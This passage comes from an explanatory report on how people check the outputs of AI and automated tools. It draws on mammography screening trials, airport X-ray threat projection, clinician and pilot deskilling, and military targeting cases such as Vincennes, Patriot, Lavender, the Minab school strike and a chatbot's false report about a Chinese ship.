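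One reader's doubt is therefore enough to delay a case but not to decide it. Under the same rule, one officer's doubt about Building 114 would stop the strike until several people had discussed it. A staff can follow this rule only if its readers agree about most cases. If two independent reviewers each misjudged 30 per cent of nominations, as in the invented case, they would disagree about 42 per cent of them.

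Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives detection rates of about 70 to 72 per cent for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Both radiologists look at the same image, so both can miss a tumour that barely shows on it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries find double reading hard to sustain because they lack experienced breast radiologists.

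### Adding AI to the reading

One option is to add the AI as an extra reader and hide its result from the radiologists. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the usual two. The trial also tested the AI as a replacement for one radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (ratio 1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

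MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, used the AI for triage. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also had the AI's findings to help them. The comparison group received standard double reading.

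*Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the trial's three analyses. With AI, radiologists did 44.2 per cent less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), but this difference could be due to chance. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm), so the benefit of the extra detections is uncertain.

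*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also reports gains from routine programmes in Denmark and Germany. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of those gains.

| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Decides between one reader and two, and supports them | 6.4 and 5.0 | 44.2% less reading |
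| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supports a single reader | 5.70 and 5.01 | No significant change in recalls |
| PRAIM, Germany | Supports radiologists in routine screening | 6.7 and 5.7 | Recalls of 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 |
| Danish national programme | Assists double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 | False positives of 1.63% and 2.39%; 33.5% less reading |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the results of the MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM studies, because they tested different things. None of them shows whether radiologists should see the AI's result before or after making their own judgement. MASAI compared standard reading with a package of AI triage and on-screen help, so its gain could have come from either or both.

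### What a second reader could do in targeting

Triage would let a staff facing 1,000 nominations a day reserve second readings for the doubtful ones, but the tool's output would then determine how closely people check its work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* illustrates this problem using past mammograms from Norway. The software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0 per cent of those that emerged between screening rounds. Under MASAI's rule, only one person would have read the mammograms for more than half of these later cancers, though some were probably not yet visible to anyone. A newer version did better on the first group (93.5 per cent) but not on the second (44.5 per cent).

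In targeting, the equivalent mistake would be to give a second reader only the nominations with low confidence scores. One officer alone might then approve Building 114, which scored 0.87. A staff could guard against this by also sending a random sample of high-scoring nominations to a second reader.

In double reading, two radiologists can notice something that the mammography AI missed, because the AI does not choose which part of the breast to photograph. Double reading would often lack this advantage in targeting. Two officers who share the tool's folder on Building 114 are less likely to notice what the tool missed, so the second officer would be more useful with access to the archive.

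Clinics also learn of their mistakes, because tissue tests show whether a suspicious shadow was cancer and many missed cancers cause symptoms later. MASAI could therefore check whether cutting readings by 44 per cent had done harm. A targeting staff that halved its second readings might never find out whether it had done harm. Unlike a clinic, it also faces an enemy who could learn what earns a low-risk score and arrange for decoys to get one.

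### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners look for bombs, guns and knives that hardly ever appear, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which about 2 per cent of images contained the item people were looking for, compared with 50 per cent in others. When the items were rare, people found a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and looked at fewer objects before answering. An officer who checks the output of a very reliable tool has a similar problem, because the tool's errors are rare.

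Many airports use threat image projection. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, software inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. This makes targets more common and gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. The system also records screeners' responses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) adds that screeners who catch an inserted weapon image learn immediately that it was fictional. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

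Airports mainly use the system for training and monitoring. To find out whether planted items also help people to notice real ones, Becker and colleagues gave students a much simpler task, finding a letter T among Ls. In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. They found more of the real targets when the session included 50 extra displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered through the session made no clear difference.

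In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was of one kind, they became better at finding that kind but no better at finding the other. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students, who found 75.6 per cent of the real targets with planted items and 68.0 per cent without. With planted items, they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often in the planted displays, but they did not inspect significantly more of the display before deciding that it held no target. Planted errors thus seem to direct attention to familiar kinds of error more than they make people vigilant in general. A fourth experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

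Other remedies have done less well. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept missing rare targets even when they had to wait before answering, or were told which parts of the display they had not looked at. Adding a second reader had mixed results. The failure of the delay is a reason to doubt that making officers wait before they can approve a target will, by itself, get them to notice a reliable tool's rare mistakes.

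### How planted errors can mislead

The recorded hit rate covers only planted weapons. If those are easier to see than real ones, or look pasted in, the rate will make screeners seem better than they are. A screener who flagged every bag would also score 100 per cent. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out all four outcomes of a screener's decision, including harmless bags sent for a second search. A force that planted faulty target nominations to test its officers would also need to count the sound nominations they refused, or it would reward officers simply for refusing.

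Airports plant weapons that are visible on the screen, but the flaw in a wrong target nomination may lie outside the folder. If supervisors planted a nomination of a bakery with a misdated photograph, officers would learn to check dates but would still approve Building 114, whose dates were all correct. A better planted case would have a flawless folder and a daytime photograph of the flour queue in the archive, so that only an officer who looked beyond the folder would catch the error.

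Unlike clinics, airports have an adversary, because smugglers try to deceive screeners. But a library of planted images contains only tricks somebody has already thought of. The experiment with two letters suggests that practice on old decoys would do little to help an officer facing a new kind.

Checking planted items also takes staff time. In the first experiment, students checked 50 planted displays for every 250 real ones. At that rate, a staff with 1,000 real nominations would have to check 200 planted ones as well, which would reduce the time for each from 2.4 minutes to 2. Fewer might work, but the experiment did not test that. Planted items are also more dangerous in targeting than at an airport, where confusion over a planted gun causes a delay. A planted nomination that nobody removes could get people killed, so supervisors would need to keep planted nominations in a system that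 cannot pass them on to a weapon.

### Colonoscopists when the AI is off

Doctors performing a colonoscopy use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the screen, and in randomised trials they have raised this rate by about 8 percentage points on average.

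*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

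Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra work alone might have made doctors miss more (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that the centres could take more people from their waiting lists because Poland had suspended its screening programme, and they acknowledge that this could have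 distorted the comparison. They also note that the largest falls came at the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The results with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, down from 28.4 per cent before they had AI, although this difference could be chance. If the doctors had become worse only at working without AI, their detection rate with it should not have fallen. If the fall was real, either the patients or the workload had changed, or the doctors had also become worse at finding adenomas with AI.

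Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. If so, the doctors still had the skill but used it less. Judge-first procedures could then have the same problem, because an officer who knows that the tool's output is coming may put less effort into the first judgement.

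A later trial found no decline in how often doctors detected a growth of at least 5 millimetres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
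| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI was statistically significant. Their odds of finding a growth were almost the same before and after the AI period (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), after adjusting for differences between doctors but not between patients. A modest loss or gain remains possible, especially as three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The prospective design makes this better evidence than the Polish study, but the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI completely instead of switching between days with and without it. Deskilling within months is therefore a plausible but unestablished risk.

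In a published response, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a doctor who leaves part of a task to a reliable tool may be giving more attention to the rest. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same correspondence, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

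The Polish results cast some doubt on the first recommendation. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, which is far more practice than most armed forces could offer. If the AI did cause the fall, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it. People may also need feedback on their practice, or a reason to try hard at it.

Separate audits would be valuable in targeting but harder to carry out. A hospital can use a detection rate without knowing what each doctor missed, because similar groups of patients should have adenomas about equally often. The number of ammunition stores in a district is not predictable in this way, and the enemy can change it overnight. A force would therefore have to test its officers' unaided judgement on cases with known answers.

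### Which flying skills fade

Pilots have worried about lost skills for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make) switched off. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

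The pilots had largely kept their skill at physically controlling the aircraft. They went off course in only one of 48 assignments when flying an arrival without the autopilot or flight director. They did much worse when they had to keep track of their position and work out what came next. Without the flight computer, seven pilots misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the whole exercise without an error.

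Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned of a faulty altimeter, then made one altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots commented that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. All five who didn't check strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. A targeting officer could similarly feel uneasy about a folder but approve it without consulting another source.

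Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep a skill if they actively follow what the automation is doing, but a correlation among 16 pilots cannot prove it. An outside expert quoted by Inside Science considered the sample reasonable, given the cost of realistic simulator studies. The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it did not measure how much anyone's skills had declined.

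Older research summarised by Casner and colleagues found that newly trained pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their physical skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, calculate and recognise abnormal situations. This is worrying for targeting because validation relies almost entirely on mental skills. After a year with the tool, an officer may still handle maps and imagery fluently but have forgotten how to build a case from scattered reports. Recruits who learn the job with the tool may never acquire that ability.

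### Flying by hand to stay in practice

The main US guidance on keeping these skills is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which does not bind airlines. It encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator, sometimes for the whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises airlines to avoid blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and quotas of manual flying hours that lack scientific support.

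The FAA treats manual flying as mental as well as physical work, which can include navigating without a moving map. It warns that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's true ability, and recommends unexpected scenarios. The experiment with 16 pilots supports that advice. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few well-known failures. The FAA bases its recommendations on studies of accidents and incidents, but does not report how much skill its programme of manual flying preserves.

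A targeting staff could copy much of this. Officers could regularly build and validate a case without the tool, with somebody else checking the result before any strike. Most flights have quiet stretches for practice, but in a war another nomination is always waiting. Leaving the timing to the commander would therefore work less well than it does in a cockpit, and the practice would probably need protected hours. Nobody has shown how many hours would be enough, and the FAA's caution about arbitrary quotas applies here too.

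Officers often never learn whether they judged a live case correctly, so practising on live cases without AI help could entrench bad habits. They would learn more from old cases with known outcomes, provided instructors keep changing the details. For example, trucks outside a warehouse might be carrying shells in one week's exercise and be decoys in the next.

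## What is known from AI-assisted targeting in war

Few wartime cases of machine-assisted targeting have a known outcome, and most of those became public because people died. The best documented involve two air-defence systems from the 1980s, the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot. CSET counts both as early military AI because their expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) could engage aircraft and missiles automatically when operators switched that mode on.

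### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. A navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's recollections with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had tracked an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Their captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and launched his missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the readings without realising it.

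The captain relied on his crew to interpret Aegis, and they introduced the error. This probably wasn't algorithm aversion, since the crew apparently believed they were reporting what Aegis showed. The display made the mistake more likely because it gave the altitude as a number on a small screen, and operators had to work out whether it was rising.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile operators followed software that was wrong and shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The US Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot found that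 the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties with some 60 Patriot units deployed, which created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill somebody.

An order to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but Patriot crews already trusted their system too much. The British board's remark about waiting is also a good argument for delays, but only where new information can arrive during the wait.

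### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two AI targeting tools in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Israeli intelligence officers have said that Lavender rates individuals on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the army had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that the new machine produced 100 in a day.

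Most of what the public knows about how people check AI-selected targets comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In *Lavender* (2024), six officers told him that the AI tool of that name had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of the tool's lists after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each low-ranking suspect before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

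At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Confirming a target's sex would catch only the women among them. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people using a phone that had once been a militant's. Most of the men in these groups would pass the check. In the error model, an officer who checks only a target's sex, however conscientiously, is close to the reviewer who approves everything.

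The army rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently examine targets to verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

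The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look, because a directive can require an independent examination and officers under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. But neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as logs of how long each approval took and which sources the officer opened. The officers spoke anonymously, and their 20-second figure applies to low-ranking suspects, apparently early in the war. It is unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

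The Guardian reported in December 2023 that, according to the army's website, the goal with Gospel was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. Such agreement is good evidence when the person works from separate sources and feels free to disagree. It is much weaker evidence if superiors treat agreement as the goal, because an analyst who disagrees may feel that he, not the machine, has failed.

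Later reporting puts more of the responsibility on commanders than on the officers at the screens. The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024) describes an order that the Israeli army's leadership issued on 7 October 2023. It let mid-ranking officers attack a much wider range of militants and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to the investigation, officers in earlier wars with Hamas could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

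Abraham's own sources partly support this reading. In earlier wars, they said, the army attacked only senior militants in their homes, and only after officers had cross-checked the evidence at length. The list grew to tens of thousands of names because commanders decided to include the lowest ranks, and no staff could have checked that many names as thoroughly.

Better independent analysis would have done little to reduce the harm this policy caused. Suppose an officer spends a day investigating one suspect, finds a source Lavender didn't use, and correctly concludes that the man is a low-ranking fighter. The reported order would still allow the officer to approve a strike expected to kill 20 neighbours. Under the error model, this would count as appropriate reliance on a sound nomination. The model can be used to count mistakes about identity, but it can't show that a commander has set the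 permitted harm too high.

### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, spread through the US military within about five years. CSET reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, in a test that "did not go especially well". By 2022 the corps was using 20 people in place of 2,000, as described above. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. None of these figures measures how often the targets were right.

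The war against Iran tested AI-assisted targeting on a much larger scale. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and CSET cites media reports that Maven helped make that pace possible. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg, gives the fullest public account of how Maven did so. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that in past conflicts staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including assessing how well each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

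On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and ran the campaign, wrote on X that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He added that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours or even days to seconds. No public evidence contradicts his claim about final decisions. But Maven shortened an earlier stage, when staff decide which of many possible targets deserve attention.

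### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Nobody has established that AI chose the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which retells the Bloomberg account, states there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack it.

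The site did go through Maven, however. It stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the officials, staff entered it with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear whether the software raised the site's priority or passed on a ranking that people had given it.

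Information that could have saved the school had existed for years. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News adds that later reviews of the building also left that database unchanged.

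The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would be from around 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. If both reports are right, either the imagery was somewhat older or nobody recognised what it showed.

A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. All of them could approve a strike on the school in Minab in good faith if they accepted the same database entry. Minab seems to be a real case of reviewers relying on the same misleading information, the situation in which the error model predicts that extra reviewers add little.

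Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff also expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Anyone who expected such warnings would have assumed the data were current when none appeared. This is an omission error. The officials described staff as relying too heavily on Maven, which fits this kind of error better than it fits accepting a wrong recommendation.

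A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often understand the division of responsibility differently. On this account, the staff thought the tool was checking the data, while Palantir thought the staff were. A written list of the errors that the tool does not check for might have revealed this misunderstanding before the war.

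Another possible check, review by the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, had almost disappeared. The Los Angeles Times reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these units, and that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the units reviewed the site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because they had been deliberately left out of the planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Reviewers map where civilians live and work, among other things, so they start from different questions than the people compiling a targeting folder. Officials could not tell whether a review would have caught this error. The one remaining member of Centcom's team would have needed about 21 eight-hour shifts to review 1,000 targets at ten minutes each.

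A competing account would shift the blame to senior commanders. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) attributes to CNN a report that they bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its version needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, making the software issue more warnings would not help much unless somebody had to answer each one before the strike could go ahead. The warnings may also have been in the database but never reached the staff who worked in Maven.

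Hindsight makes the failure look easier to prevent than it was. Military bases have football pitches too, and a hurried analyst with 1,000 sites to consider might not look closely at one. Even so, the necessary evidence was unusually easy to get, since anyone could buy a recent satellite image. A judge-first procedure would have done little good if the officer had seen only the old folder. A rule that nobody may approve a fixed site without an image from the past few months would probably have meant that somebody saw the play markings, and it would have taken far less time than a full second investigation of every target.

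Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. They could be useful, especially if they compare old classifications with new images. But the software can't flag an analyst's 2019 remarks unless somebody connects it to the system that holds them. The functions also make the staff's earlier mistaken expectation partly true, so officers may rely on them even more to catch errors that the software still misses.

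Similar mistakes happened before Maven existed. CSET mentions NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The Belgrade case closely resembles Minab. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that databases still showed the embassy at its former address, and that an intelligence officer had doubted the target but had not managed to stop the strike. Outdated records and warnings that don't get through can therefore lead to deaths without AI. At Minab, AI may have added speed and given staff a reason to believe that someone or something else had checked.

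The official findings are still secret. Cooper ordered the investigation in March 2026 and promised Congress transparency in May, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN reporting of an earlier delay. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the country had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

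### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, a late human check did stop an operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

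The claim came from a chatbot. According to Ynetnews, relaying CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

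Commanders treated it like any other report and began to prepare an interception. Four sources told CNN that the preparations had reached an advanced stage. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to two of the sources cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI to prepare it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they halted the operation before anything happened on the water and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

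The chatbot's description of the cargo was so alarming that it worked as a nomination once it reached people who could send a boarding party, even though the chatbot was not built to nominate targets. A force that puts safeguards only on its official targeting tools would therefore have missed this case. The range of tools involved is also growing, since the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give such software to about three million military and civilian personnel.

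Using AI for the formatting probably did as much damage as the original error. Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, but in standard report form the same sentence looked like the work of a trained analyst who had weighed the sources, and it carried the authority that decision-makers normally give such work. With a provenance label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked its answer against the manifest, commanders would have known on the first day what they learned only when aircraft were in the air.

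The analyst was the first human check and had the best chance to catch the error, presumably by reading the manifest and looking up the material. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to AI may trust it too easily. The claim about pressure is plausible, but the claim about age is an impression. The young cadets at West Point rarely followed wrong advice, although they could look at the aircraft for themselves.

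The check that worked is harder to learn from, because there is no public account of what prompted it. Someone may have had a routine duty to review the evidence before any boarding, or the prospect of a clash with China may have made officials nervous enough to look again. If the stakes prompted the second look, there is little reason to expect that errors about ordinary targets would be caught. If a chatbot had misread the contents of a warehouse in Iran, the result would have been one more entry on a list of 1,000, and nobody would have had a special reason to review it again.

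CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* said the distinction was unimportant because most internal tools are copies of commercial products. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the false output was not an isolated case, but no other examples have become public in comparable detail.

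In September three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to examine both the ship report and Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes either failure. In their letter, the senators describe Minab as a case of an AI targeting platform relying on outdated geographical data, a stronger description of the software's role than the Pentagon officials gave Bloomberg.

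### What the published cases cannot measure

The evidence is better for the older cases. Official inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot cases examined the equipment and published their findings. Accounts of the newer cases depend heavily on unnamed insiders, and the armed forces or the manufacturer have denied part of the story or declined to comment.

| Case | What the machine produced | What the human check did | Basis of the account | Still disputed or unknown |
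|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct readings of a climbing airliner | The crew misreported them | Recorded data and a navy inquiry | How much the display contributed |
| Patriot, 2003 | Friendly jets classified as missiles | The crews did not prevent the firings | British and US official reports | How to divide blame between design and training |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Names of suspected militants, about 10% of them wrong in a sample | Reportedly 20 seconds for each low-ranking suspect | Anonymous officers | The army denies that the tool identifies militants |
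| Minab, 2026 | A recommended target list that included the school | Several stages missed an outdated classification | Anonymous officials and satellite images | What Maven contributed, and whether commanders bypassed warnings |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A false identification of cargo | The analyst missed it and officials caught it late | CNN's anonymous sources | What prompted the second look |

People who leak have their own reasons. An official who objected to the cuts in civilian protection has a motive to stress them, and an officer who approved a bad strike may prefer to blame the software. Companies and commanders have equally obvious motives to deny fault. Sources who agree may all have heard the story from the same colleague, in which case their agreement adds little, as with two intelligence reports from one program. The many news stories about Minab and the ship are weaker confirmation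 than they appear, since most of them repeat reporting by Bloomberg or CNN.

Nobody publishes how many nominations staff refused, so even completely accurate accounts of failures would not show how good the human checks are. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets and one of them turns out to be a school. The tool may have made 1,000 nominations, of which one was wrong, and the reviewers approved them all. Or it may have made 1,110 nominations, of which 111 were wrong, and the reviewers caught 110 of the errors. The strikes and deaths would be the same in both cases, although the reviewers caught no errors in the first and 99 per cent of them in the second. Someone reading the published accounts therefore could not tell whether the force needed better reviewers or a better tool.

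Successful checks rarely become public. If an analyst had found the 2019 remarks and removed the school from the list, there would have been no strike on it to investigate or report. The case of the Chinese ship became known only because the check came so late that aircraft had already taken off. CNN would have had nothing to report if an analyst had prevented the boarding by reading the manifest properly on the first morning.

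Refusing a sound nomination is an even harder error to find than approving a bad one. If an officer wrongly refuses to strike an ammunition store, it keeps supplying the guns, and soldiers may die from its shells weeks later without anyone connecting their deaths to the refusal. None of the newer cases involves such a refusal. Public reporting therefore makes excessive trust in machines look like the only danger, and would do so even if officers were refusing sound nominations every day.

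## Organisational measures in military rules, law and proposals

Most operators in these cases already had a duty to check the machine's output. The Israeli army says its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and the law of war requires something similar of every force. Such rules seldom set out how staff with a long queue of nominated targets should comply. Most of the organisational measures are attempts to do this.

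### The reasoning that the law requires

The duty of distinction allows a force to attack only combatants and military objectives. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but both accept the basic principles as binding.

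These duties call for different kinds of thinking. Distinction depends on a fact, such as whether Building 114 holds shells. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires an officer to presume that a normally civilian building is civilian, but she can apply that rule only if she notices her own doubt. Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit, and the usual test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time.

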